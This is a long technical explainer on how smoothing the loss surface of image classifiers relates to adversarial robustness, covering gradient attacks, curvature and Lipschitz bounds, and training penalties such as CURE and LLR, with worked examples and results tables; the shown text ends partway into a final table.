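# Smooth loss surfaces in robust training and the adversarial regions that remain

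## What is a loss surface, and what does it mean for one to be smooth?

In machine learning, a loss is a number that measures how wrong a model's output is. A loss surface is the graph of that number against either the model's input or its internal weights. Someone who knows an image classifier can alter a picture in a way that no human notices but that raises the loss sharply and makes the model name the wrong object. Many attempts to fix this weakness try to smooth the loss surface, so that a small change to the picture can cause only a small change in the loss. However, researchers use "smooth" for at least four different properties, and a model can have one without the others.

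### Classifiers and their loss

A classifier takes an input x and picks one of several classes. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, dog and truck, x is a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, one for each pixel and colour channel. A neural network turns this list into one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the results. If cat, dog and truck were the only classes, logits of 2, 1 and 0 would become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

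The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct class. In this example, the loss is 0.41 if the picture shows a cat and 2.41 if it shows a truck. Training adjusts the network's weights, written θ, to reduce the average loss over many labelled examples.

### One formula, two surfaces

The loss ℓ(x, y; θ) depends on the input x, the correct label y and the weights θ. The input loss surface is the loss as a function of the input with the weights held fixed, and an attacker moves along it by changing the input. The weight loss surface is the loss as a function of the weights with the examples held fixed, and training moves along it by changing the weights. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) compares the two surfaces because work on robustness had mostly studied the input surface, while work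 on ordinary accuracy had mostly studied the weight surface.

Logistic regression with two inputs and two weights shows the difference. It computes a score z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and gives class 1 the probability 1/(1 + e^(−z)). With weights (10, −8) and an input (0.5, 0.4) that belongs to class 1, z is 1.8, the probability of class 1 is 0.86, and the loss is 0.15.

Shifting each input number by 0.15 in the direction that raises the loss, to (0.35, 0.55), lowers the score to −0.9 and the probability to 0.29, so the model gets the answer wrong. The loss rises from 0.15 to 1.24. Shifting each weight by 0.15 in the direction that raises the loss, to (9.85, −8.15), raises it only from 0.15 to 0.17. For the loss to reach 1.24, each weight would have to shift by 3, twenty times as far, to (7, −11).

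The two surfaces are related in a linear model because a change to the input can be rewritten as a change to the weights, as Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*. The weights (7, −11) come from rewriting the attack this way. The attack cut x₁ by 30% and raised x₂ by 37.5%, and applying the same percentages to the weights instead gives the same score. The nonlinear layers of a deep network prevent this exact exchange, so any link between the two surfaces there needs a separate argument.

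### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They made imperceptible changes to photographs that caused AlexNet, an early image network, to label every altered picture they displayed as an ostrich. Random noise is much less effective than deliberate changes. On handwritten digits, noise heavy enough to make the digits hardly readable left accuracy at 51%, while deliberate changes roughly sixteen times smaller reduced it to zero.

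Making "slightly altered" precise requires a distance measure and a cut-off between small and large distances, according to *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020). Together, these form a threat model, and the cut-off is the perturbation budget, written ε. An adversarial example is an input x + δ that the model misclassifies, where the size of δ is at most ε.

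Most papers use one of two distances. The L-infinity norm of a change is the largest change to any single number in the input. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers usually rescale to between 0 and 1. An L-infinity budget of 8/255 therefore lets the attacker move each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image up or down by as much as 8 steps, about 3% of the range. The L2 norm is straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The usual L2 budget on CIFAR-10 is 0.5. An attacker can use all of it to move one value halfway across its range, or spread it evenly and move every value by about 2.3 steps.

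These budgets are conventions. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust models, adopted them from earlier work, which chose them so that the true label should stay the same anywhere within the budget. *How to compare adversarial robustness* argues that a comparison between two models at one budget may not hold at a slightly larger or smaller one, and found that 12 of 22 conference papers reported results for only one budget. A more basic objection is that real attackers do not keep to norm bounds. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) accepts this but defends norm-bounded tests because a model that fails them will almost certainly fail against realistic attacks, though one that passes may fail too.

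Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under every change within the budget. Nobody can compute it exactly for a large network, since the problem is NP-hard even for very small ones. Researchers instead run the strongest attacks they have and count the inputs that the model still classifies correctly. An attack can miss an adversarial example that exists, so the published figure is an upper bound on the true one. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) covers 98 RobustBench models for CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. The most robust of them classifies 93.6% of clean images correctly and 75.28% under attack. So for about 18 in every 100 test images, the model classifies the clean image correctly but fails after a change of at most about 3% per colour value.

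### Attacking by gradient, and training against the attack

The gradient of the loss with respect to the input, ∇ₓℓ, lists how fast the loss changes as each input number changes. For a short step δ, the loss rises by about the dot product of δ and the gradient. Under an L-infinity budget, the way to make that product as large as possible is to move every value by the full ε, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative:

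x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓℓ)

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced this method as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It takes one gradient computation. The shift from (0.5, 0.4) to (0.35, 0.55) above is an FGSM attack with ε = 0.15. FGSM finds the worst possible change exactly for logistic regression, but for a deep network its result is a guess, because the gradient at x may be a poor guide to the loss ε away.

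Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. The attack increases the loss, so the "descent" is on the negative loss. Whenever a step leaves the budget, the attack moves the input back to the nearest permitted point, which under L-infinity means clipping each value. The extra steps make the attack much stronger on an ordinary network. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, attacked a normally trained CIFAR-10 classifier with a budget of 4/255. Its accuracy was 38.0% under FGSM and 0.2% under PGD with twenty steps.

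Adversarial training puts such attacks inside the training loop. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a minimum over a maximum:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over permitted δ of ℓ(x + δ, y; θ) ]

The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the most damaging permitted change to each input, and the trainer solves the outer minimum by finding weights that keep the loss small even after that change. In practice, each round runs PGD on a batch of images against the current weights, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. If the inner maximum were exact and the resulting loss small enough on every input, no permitted change to any of those inputs could fool the model. PGD finds only good local maxima, so the trained network does not have this guarantee. The procedure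 also takes a lot of computation, because every PGD step requires another backward pass through the network.

### Curvature and the Lipschitz constant

A gradient describes slope at one point. Curvature describes how fast the slope changes, and the second derivatives that measure it fill a square table called the Hessian matrix, H. For a CIFAR-10 image and the input loss surface, H has 3,072 rows and 3,072 columns. Its eigenvalues give the curvature along a set of perpendicular directions, and a large positive one marks a direction in which the loss bends sharply upwards. Near x the loss is approximately

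ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + δ·∇ₓℓ + ½ δᵀHδ

Many networks compute functions made of flat pieces joined at creases, so the second derivatives of their logits are zero almost everywhere, and an exact Hessian misses the bending at the creases. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore compare the gradients at two points a small but finite distance apart, which measures curvature at the scale relevant to an attacker.

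The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. If it is L, moving the input by r moves the output by at most L times r. One can bound it globally, for all inputs, or locally, in the region around one input. *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (Huster, Chiang and Chadha, 2018) draws the same distinction. In the two-weight model, the score z has an L2 Lipschitz constant of 12.8, the length of the weight vector. The score starts at 1.8 and has to reach zero before the answer flips, so no L2 change shorter than 1.8/12.8 = 0.14 can flip it. A distance below which the answer provably cannot flip is called a certified radius. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives the general version of the argument.

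For deep networks, the easy bound is loose. Szegedy and colleagues bounded each layer of AlexNet separately and noted that the product of these bounds is a bound for the whole network. Their eight figures range from 2.75 to 11 and multiply to nearly 800,000. They cautioned that a large bound does not show that adversarial examples exist, although a small one would rule them out.

### Four things called smooth

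We can use these tools to distinguish the different meanings of "smooth". The last column of the table gives each quantity for the two-weight model at the input (0.5, 0.4). The quantities have different units, so their sizes cannot be compared.

| Meaning of "smooth" | What has to be small | Two-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Small input gradient | Length of the gradient with respect to the input | 1.8 |
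| Small input curvature | Largest eigenvalue of the Hessian with respect to the input | 20 |
| Local linearity | Largest gap, anywhere within the budget, between the loss and its straight-line prediction | 0.71 at ε = 0.15 |
| Flatness in the weights | Largest eigenvalue of the Hessian with respect to the weights | 0.05 |

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) introduced the measure of local linearity in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*. It is the maximum of |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δ·∇ₓℓ| over all permitted perturbations δ. Unlike a gradient or a Hessian at a single point, it covers the whole neighbourhood that the budget allows.

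A surface can be smooth in one sense but not in others. A steep linear ramp has no curvature and perfect local linearity, yet the loss rises quickly along it. A plateau that ends in a cliff just inside the perturbation budget has zero gradient and zero curvature at the data point, but is far from linear across the region the budget allows. A gradient attack that starts on the plateau has no slope to follow, even though adversarial examples are close by. This is one form of gradient masking, in which gradient attacks fail for reasons other than robustness.

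Flatness in the weights depends on how the network is parameterized. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation* notes that with the common ReLU nonlinearity, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves the network's output unchanged for every input. This rescaling does change the curvature with respect to those weights. Careful measurements therefore scale weight changes to the size of the weights.

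### The data manifold

Nearly every list of 3,072 numbers looks like static when displayed as an image. The manifold hypothesis is the assumption that natural images lie on or near a much lower-dimensional set, the data manifold, within the space of all possible images. An input away from that set is off-manifold, and much of the debate about adversarial examples is about whether they are mostly off-manifold.

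Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated how many dimensions the set has. They measured how quickly an image's nearest neighbours accumulate with distance, since in a d-dimensional set the number of points within radius r grows roughly as r to the power d. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with 150,528 numbers each, they got between 26 and 43 dimensions, depending on how many neighbours they counted. They also say we cannot be sure that a dataset resembles a sample from a manifold at all.

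Such figures may be unreliable. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux (2025), in *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, tested eight estimators on a sphere known to be five-dimensional and found that adding a little noise raised all the estimates. *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (2022) found that the estimated dimension varies widely between classes in most image datasets, which fits several separate manifolds better than a single one. "Off-manifold" is still a useful idea, but nobody knows exactly what the manifold looks like.

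### How far out?

Researchers measure smoothness at data points or within a small distance of them. If each pixel value can change by at most 8/255, the permitted versions of a CIFAR-10 image form a cube that fills about one part in 10^3694 of the space of possible images. Almost all the rest of the space is noise that no camera would produce, but the classifier still assigns a class to every point in it. Some of those points form adversarial regions, which are connected sets of inputs to which the model gives the same wrong class. Does smoothness around data points protect a model from these regions, and if so, how far from the data?

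## Why should a smoother surface make a model harder to fool?

To fool a model, an attacker has to raise the loss enough, within the perturbation budget, to change the predicted class. If the loss starts low, rises gently and does not steepen, it cannot get that high. We can measure each of these conditions and calculate how much the attacker can raise the loss.

### Many small slopes

An FGSM step raises the loss by about ε times the sum of the absolute slopes, known as the gradient's L1 norm. Under an L2 budget, the worst short step points straight along the gradient, and the rise is about ε times the gradient's length. In general, an attack with a budget of ε in the Lp norm raises the loss by about

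ε · ‖∇ₓℓ‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

The q-norm is called the dual of the p-norm. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) uses this formula to explain why imperceptible changes do so much harm.

Suppose each of the 3,072 slopes for a CIFAR-10 image has size 0.01. Changing one value by 8/255 raises the loss by at most 0.0003. Changing all of them by the same amount, each in its worst direction, raises it by 0.96. If the directions are random, the loss typically moves by about 0.02, because most of the rises and falls cancel.

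Goodfellow and colleagues had made the same point about linear models. If n weights have average size m, changing every input by ε can shift the score by εmn, which grows with the number of inputs even though no single change gets larger. Their logistic regression model for telling handwritten 3s from 7s misclassified 1.6% of clean images and 99% of images altered by an FGSM attack with ε = 0.25.

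In real networks the problem grows more slowly than n, because a neuron with more inputs starts training with smaller weights. Standard initialisation gives a neuron with d inputs weights of size about 1/√d, so the sum of d slopes grows as √d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved this for common architectures at the start of training. To test whether it still holds after training, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels a side to up to 256 by copying pixels. The larger images contained no new information and accuracy stayed the same, but the gradient's L1 norm still grew as √d, and the networks became easier to fool. Strong enough adversarial training removed the effect.

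They also found that a network's average gradient norm almost determined how vulnerable it was, regardless of which of several training methods they had used. This is good evidence that slopes matter, but the attacks in that experiment changed each value by only 0.5% of its range. The usual budget of 8/255 is about six times larger, so the slope can change more over that distance.

### What curvature adds

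Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues calculated how a changing slope affects the smallest perturbation that fools a classifier, assuming that the loss near x is exactly quadratic. Here g is the gradient, ν is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, and c is how much the loss must rise for the model to err. With two classes, the model errs when the loss passes ln 2, about 0.693, because the correct class then has less than half the probability.

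A step of length α in any direction raises the loss by at most ‖g‖α + ½να². Setting this equal to c and solving for α gives a lower bound on the length of r*, the smallest fooling perturbation in the L2 norm:

‖r*‖ ≥ (‖g‖/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1)

For the upper bound, consider an attacker who moves straight along u, the direction of greatest curvature. The slope along that path is |g·u|, so the attacker needs to go no further than

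‖r*‖ ≤ (|g·u|/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/(g·u)²) − 1)

Both bounds shrink as the curvature increases, and they are equal when the gradient points along u. On CIFAR-10, the average alignment |g·u|/‖g‖ was 0.43 for an ordinary network and 0.90 after fine-tuning on adversarial examples. For two random directions, it is about 0.02.

Suppose an input has a clean loss of 0.1, so the correct class has a probability of 90%. Let the gradient norm be 1 and the L2 budget 0.5. The slope can then add 0.5 to the loss. If the largest curvature is 20, curvature can add another ½ × 20 × 0.5² = 2.5. The loss could then reach 3.1, which would reduce the correct class's probability to 4.5%. If the largest curvature is 0.5, curvature adds at most 0.06 and the loss stays below about 0.66. Because this is less than ln 2, the correct class still has a probability above one half, so the model still predicts it. The smallest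 perturbation that fools the model must have an L2 norm of at least 0.20 in the first case and 0.52 in the second.

This is compatible with Goodfellow and colleagues' claim that adversarial examples arise because networks are too linear, since the two papers compare a steep straight slope with different things. Goodfellow and colleagues compared it with a function that levels off around each training point, while Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared it with a function that is equally steep at the data point and then bends upwards. A steep slope is bad in both accounts, and upward bending makes it worse. Goodfellow and colleagues also noted that a shallow linear model cannot be level around every training point and still give different points different labels. A deep network can do this if it bends between the points.

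Slope and curvature are hard to separate in measurements. Multiplying a loss by ten multiplies both its gradient and its Hessian by ten, although the surface is no more bent relative to its slope. Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, therefore divide the size of the Hessian by the size of the gradient and call the result normalised curvature. They compared two networks on CIFAR-100, the hundred-class version of CIFAR-10. The one trained to have small gradients had a smaller Hessian than the one designed for low curvature (777 against 1,144), but its normalised curvature was higher (89 against 70).

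Srinivas and colleagues also proved a bound that does not assume a quadratic loss. If the normalised curvature is nowhere above C, a step of length r changes the loss by at most

r‖g‖ · (1 + rC·e^(rC))

With a gradient norm of 1 and a step of 0.5, the formula gives a limit of 0.66 for C = 0.5 but more than 110,000 for C = 20. The paper's standard CIFAR-100 network had an average C of 271. The formula supports the claim that a model with less curvature is safer than one with equally small gradients and more curvature, but for a real network the limit is too large to be useful.

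### Straightness across the whole budget

The quadratic assumption can make a model look safer than it is. For the two-weight logistic model of the previous section, the formula of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues gives 0.159 as the size of the smallest perturbation that fools the model, but the true size is 0.141. The curvature is 20 at the data point but rises to 41 at the decision boundary, so the loss climbs faster than the quadratic predicts. Putting 41 into the formula gives 0.124, which is a valid lower bound because the curvature of this model never exceeds 41.

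Qin and colleagues avoid the problem by using their measure of local linearity, the largest gap between the loss and its straight-line prediction, which they write γ(ε, x). For every permitted δ,

|ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x)| ≤ |δ·∇ₓℓ| + γ(ε, x)

This bound holds because the change in the loss is the straight-line prediction plus an error that is, by definition, never larger than γ. In the two-weight model with an L-infinity budget of 0.15, the straight-line prediction is a rise of 0.38 and γ is 0.71. Their sum, 1.09, is exactly how much the FGSM attack raised the loss.

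A small γ also limits the slope, because cross-entropy cannot fall below zero. If the loss were both steep and nearly straight, a step downhill would take it below zero. So, if the opposite step is also permitted, |δ·∇ₓℓ| is at most ℓ(x) + γ. In the example with curvature 0.5, the clean loss is 0.1 and γ is at most 0.0625. A real cross-entropy loss with those values would have a gradient norm of at most 0.325, not 1, and could not rise above 0.325 within the budget. The figure of 0.66 was therefore too pessimistic. Qin and colleagues derive a similar limit in a different way and conclude that a penalty on γ can be enough without a separate penalty on the gradient.

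However, finding γ exactly requires finding the worst point in the whole neighbourhood, which is as hard as finding the strongest attack. Qin and colleagues estimated γ with 50 gradient steps, but such a search can miss the worst point and return too low a value. So although the inequality is proven, the value of γ used in it is usually an estimate.

### Margins and Lipschitz constants

Another version of the argument uses the logits instead of the loss. The margin is the logit of the correct class minus the largest of the other logits, and the answer changes only when the margin falls to zero. If the list of logits has an L2 Lipschitz constant of L, an input change of length r moves it by at most Lr. The most efficient way to close the margin is to lower the top logit and raise the runner-up by the same amount, which closes it by √2 times the distance moved. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018),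 in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, concluded that no perturbation shorter than

margin / (√2 · L)

can fool the network. With logits of 2, 1 and 0, the margin is 1. If L is 2, the safe distance is 0.35.

Doubling every logit doubles both the margin and L, so the safe distance does not depend on the logits' scale. The formula also shows why smoothness alone is not enough. A constant function has a Lipschitz constant of zero, and no change to a picture can alter its answer, but it gives every picture the same label. Tsuzuku and colleagues point out that if training requires a large enough safe distance, constant functions become the best solution.

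L only has to hold near the input in question. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, gave the first guarantees of this kind for individual inputs. Those guarantees required a differentiable function, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) extended them to ReLU networks, which are not differentiable everywhere. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a systematic review, still presents the argument in much the same form.

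Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated where the formula loses accuracy in an ordinary network. Their computed bound on the global Lipschitz constant was about 40 times too large. Using the global constant instead of the local one loosened the guarantee by a factor of only 1.13, and the smallest adversarial perturbation they found was 1.82 times the length guaranteed by the local constant. So the argument itself is fairly tight, and most of the inaccuracy comes from the difficulty of computing L, which is the main obstacle for formal certificates.

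### Can a classifier be both smooth and accurate?

If a photo of a cat and a photo of a dog are nearly identical, an accurate classifier's logits have to change quickly between them, so the classifier cannot be smooth there. Whether this happens depends on how far apart the classes are. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) call data r-separated if any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart. They proved that for r-separated data there is always a classifier that is perfectly accurate, locally Lipschitz around the data and impossible to fool with any perturbation up to size r.

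Their proof constructs the classifier. For each class i, let

fᵢ(x) = (distance from x to the nearest member of class i) / r

and choose the class with the smallest score. An input from class y has a score of 0 for its own class and at least 2 for every other class. Moving it by r changes each distance by at most r and therefore each score by at most 1. Its own class now scores at most 1 and the others at least 1, so no other class can get ahead.

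They then measured the separation in four image collections, using the L-infinity distance. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet's classes. The last column gives half the separation (the radius the theorem covers) divided by the usual budget.

| Dataset | Usual budget ε | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Protected radius ÷ ε |
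|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 3.4 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 1.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 18 |

The SVHN and Restricted ImageNet figures exclude a handful of noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels. Distances from test images to training images of other classes were slightly larger in all four collections.

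Yang and colleagues were responding to an earlier claim that robustness inevitably reduces accuracy. The theoretical example behind that claim uses classes that overlap because of random noise, and the conflict appears only when the perturbation is at least as large as the distance between the class averages. The measurements are good evidence that the standard benchmarks are not like this, but weaker evidence about photographs in general, since a larger collection would contain closer pairs. The L-infinity distance is also a generous measure of separation, because it counts two images as far apart if even one colour value differs a lot. Shifting a picture by one pixel can cause such a difference at any sharp edge.

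The theorem's larger limitation is that it proves a robust classifier exists without showing how to train one. The classifier in the proof needs the distance to every possible member of each class, including pictures nobody has taken. With only a training set, we can measure the distance to the nearest training image, but a new photo of a cat may be far from all the cats in the set.

Researchers disagree about what prevents networks from being robust. Huster and colleagues had already shown that separated data allow a Lipschitz function with a guarantee of half the separation. They blamed underfitting, because networks trained for a small global Lipschitz constant had guarantees about as weak on training images as on new ones. Yang and colleagues instead found poor generalisation in adversarially trained networks, one of which correctly classified 93% of attacked CIFAR-10 training images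 but only 44% of attacked test images. The two findings concern different training methods, so both may be right. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) agrees with Yang and colleagues that the difficulty lies in generalisation, and argues that the amount of training data is very important.

### An easier search during training

A separate argument for smoothness is that it helps adversarial training find damaging perturbations. The gradient steps that search for them easily get stuck on a jagged input loss surface, but a single full-sized step finds the worst perturbation if the surface is perfectly linear.

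*Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) extends this to curved surfaces. It replaces the fixed budget with a penalty that grows with distance from the original input. If the loss has limited curvature and the penalty is heavy enough, the loss minus the penalty curves downwards everywhere and has a single peak, which gradient steps can reach. For example, if the curvature of the loss is at most 20 and the penalty is λ‖δ‖², any λ above 10 is enough. A rougher surface needs a heavier penalty, which limits the easy search to smaller perturbations.

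Qin and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks against PGD with different numbers of steps. With one or two steps, γ was around 10, and a strong attack reduced accuracy to zero. With four or more steps, γ was around 0.1, and accuracy under attack was about 46%. The networks trained against weak attacks had become jagged enough to defeat a short gradient search, but not robust. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that simple attacks work almost as well as complex ones on a smoother network. After they fine-tuned a network on adversarial examples, it classified 61.0% of images correctly under FGSM and 56.9% under twenty-step PGD, a gap of 4.1 points, compared with 38 points for the original network.

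Changing a network's activation function, the nonlinear step each neuron applies, can make the surface smoother. The slope of the usual choice, ReLU, jumps from 0 to 1 when its input crosses zero. *Smooth Adversarial Training* (2020) conjectures that this jump degrades the gradients used to find perturbations, and replaces ReLU with smooth approximations such as (1/α)·ln(1 + e^(αx)) with α = 10. But *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) found no consistent benefit from smooth activations on CIFAR-10. The smooth activation Swish improved results by about one percentage point, and the ranking of the others changed when the training set grew.

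Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, offer a possible explanation. They varied how sharply the activation bends and found that robust accuracy was highest when the activation's largest second derivative was between 4 and 10. The approximation with α = 10 has a largest second derivative of 2.5, which would make it too smooth by this measure. Yu, Su and Zhu trained only one network for each setting. They also attribute the result to the curvature of the loss surface over the weights, so it does not directly test the input bounds above.

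The smoothness of the loss with respect to the weights also matters, because a slight change in the weights can completely change the worst perturbation of an image, and the gradient that guides training then changes abruptly too. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, studied attacks that change only a few pixels, for which these abrupt changes are especially large. A network trained against a one-step version of the attack had a robust accuracy of zero, compared with 36.2% for one trained against twenty steps. Smoothing the loss, partly by replacing all-or-nothing labels with softer ones, removed much of the gap between one-step and multi-step training.

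### What the bounds take for granted

A smoother surface helps only if the model is right on the clean input, because the inequalities that limit how easily a correct answer can change also apply to a wrong one. If the clean loss is 3 and the surface is nearly level, the model is wrong at that input and at every point around it. The lower bound on the fooling distance also depends on how confident the model is in the correct answer. In the example with gradient norm 1 and curvature 0.5, raising the clean loss from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts the bound from 0.52 to 0.18.

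The bound has to hold throughout the ball, the set of all inputs within the budget. A small gradient at the centre is not enough, because the surface may steepen a short distance away. Smoothness around training images also doesn't automatically carry over to new ones. Srinivas and colleagues found gradient and Hessian norms more than ten times larger on test images than on training images, and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues saw gradient norms fall on training images while they rose on test images.

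**A guarantee's budget has to match the attack it is meant to stop.** An attacker with an L-infinity budget of 8/255 who changes all 3,072 values by that amount moves the image an L2 distance of 1.74, so a guarantee for an L2 radius of 0.5 does not cover the attack. It also does not cover a rotated picture or a sticker on a road sign, which can be much further away in either norm without changing what a person sees.

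Outside the ball, the bounds don't limit the loss. Even the classifier in Yang and colleagues' theorem, which is safe up to half the distance between classes, has to label the rest of the space. It gives every image of pure static the label of the nearest class.

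## Do training methods that smooth the surface produce robust models?

Training methods that smooth the loss surface do largely produce robust models. Networks trained with a penalty on the surface's slope, curvature or departure from linearity withstand strong attacks nearly as well as networks trained on adversarial examples, and sometimes slightly better. But the smoothest network is not always the most robust, and the best results also depend on extra training data. The evidence that flattening the loss surface over the weights improves robustness is weaker, because most methods that do this also change something else.

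### Curvature falls during adversarial training

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took a normally trained ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image network, and trained it on adversarial examples for another 20 epochs (passes through the training set). Starting from a trained network let them separate the effect of the adversarial examples from the other effects of training from scratch. They then estimated all 3,072 eigenvalues of the input Hessian at 100 random CIFAR-10 test images and averaged them across the images. In the original network, a few eigenvalues were large and the rest were small. After the extra training, the large ones were much smaller. The same happened on SVHN.

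Lower curvature could make the network robust, or it could be a side effect. To find out, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained without adversarial examples and penalised curvature directly.

### A curvature penalty, step by step

Their method is called CURE, for curvature regularization. Ideally it would penalise the sum of the squared eigenvalues of the Hessian, which equals the average of ‖Hz‖² over random directions z. Estimating that average takes a backward pass through the network for every direction, and most directions have little curvature. The gradient tends to point in a highly curved direction, so CURE checks only one direction near it. For each training image x:

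1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, ∇ₓℓ(x).
2. Replace each entry by its sign and divide the result by its length. This gives z, the direction of an FGSM attack.
3. Move a short distance h along z and compute the gradient there.
4. Compute the penalty R = ‖∇ₓℓ(x + hz) − ∇ₓℓ(x)‖². On a straight surface the two gradients are equal and R is zero.
5. Update the weights to reduce ℓ(x) + γR, where γ sets the strength of the penalty.

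For the two-weight logistic model at the input (0.5, 0.4), with h = 0.1, the gradient changes from (−1.4, 1.1) to (−3.7, 3.0), so R is 8.6.

CURE perturbs the image in the same direction as FGSM training, but it trains the network to have the same loss gradient at the perturbed point as at the original image. FGSM training instead lowers the loss at the perturbed point, which does not make a network robust to stronger attacks.

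Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues applied CURE to already trained networks for 20 epochs, raising h gradually from 0 to 1.5 during the first five. They tested the resulting networks on CIFAR-10 using twenty-step PGD with perturbations of up to 8/255. The second network is a WideResNet, which has more channels in each layer.

| Network and images | Normal training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
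| ResNet-18, clean | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18, attacked | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet, clean | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| WideResNet, attacked | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

CURE achieved 83% of adversarial training's robust accuracy on the smaller network and 90% on the larger one. Its penalty needs two backward passes, compared with about ten for a strong attack. On SVHN, with a perturbation budget of 12/255, CURE reached 28.4% robust accuracy, compared with 33% for an adversarially trained network from another paper.

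A penalty on gradients could make gradient attacks fail without making the network robust, which is called gradient masking, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran further attacks on the WideResNet. Raising PGD from 20 steps to 100 lowered its accuracy only from 41.4% to 41.1%. SPSA, which estimates slopes from loss values instead of using the network's gradients, left it at 44.5%. These results make it unlikely that masking explains most of the gain.

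### A penalty on departures from a straight line

CURE compares gradients at only two points. Qin and colleagues instead penalised γ(ε, x), which covers the whole budget. Their local linearity regularizer (LLR) uses a few gradient steps to search for the permitted change δ with the largest gap between the loss and its straight-line prediction. It then adds to the ordinary loss a multiple of that gap and a multiple of |δ·∇ₓℓ|, the size of the change in loss that the straight line predicts for the same δ.

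Like adversarial training, LLR needs a search for every image, but the search can be shorter. On ImageNet, LLR made training five times faster on the same hardware. In a test on 1,000 images, the resulting network classified 47% correctly under a strong attack with a budget of 4/255, the best published result at the time.

Qin and colleagues also retrained the competing methods on the same WideResNet design and tested them all on the full CIFAR-10 test set with a perturbation budget of 8/255. These methods included TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between a model's outputs on clean and perturbed images. The strongest attack perturbed each image towards every wrong class in turn.

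| Training | Clean | 20-step attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.1% | 56.8% | 48.8% |
| TRADES | 87.4% | 51.6% | 49.5% |
| CURE | 84.3% | 48.6% | 45.4% |
| LLR | 86.8% | 54.2% | 51.1% |

Whether adversarial training or LLR looks more robust depends on the attack. Adversarial training scored 2.5 points higher than LLR under the 20-step attack but 2.3 points lower under the strongest one. Its score fell 8 points from the first attack to the second, while LLR's and CURE's each fell about 3. This fits the idea that when the loss surface is closer to linear, an attack with few steps can do most of the damage that a stronger attack would.

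But details of the training procedure mattered more than these differences. A CURE network that others had published scored 37.6% under the strongest attack, about 8 points lower than the version Qin and colleagues trained themselves. They attribute most improvements of this kind to a better schedule for the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update. A two-point lead over methods from other papers is therefore weak evidence that training for straightness works better than adversarial training.

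### A penalty on slope alone

The simplest penalty uses only the gradient at the original image. For years it gave poor results on large datasets. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, made it work on ImageNet with a Swin Transformer, a modern image network. They minimised

0.8 · ℓ(x) + 1.2 · (ε/σ) · ‖∇ₓℓ(x)‖₁

where ε is 4/255 and σ = 0.225 corrects for the rescaling of the images. Apart from the weighting, the second term is the first-order estimate of how much an L-infinity attack can raise the loss. Training never uses a perturbed image.

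They tested the network with AutoAttack, a fixed combination of attacks that RobustBench uses as its standard. One of these attacks uses no gradients.

| Training | Clean | Budget 1/255 | Budget 2/255 | Budget 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
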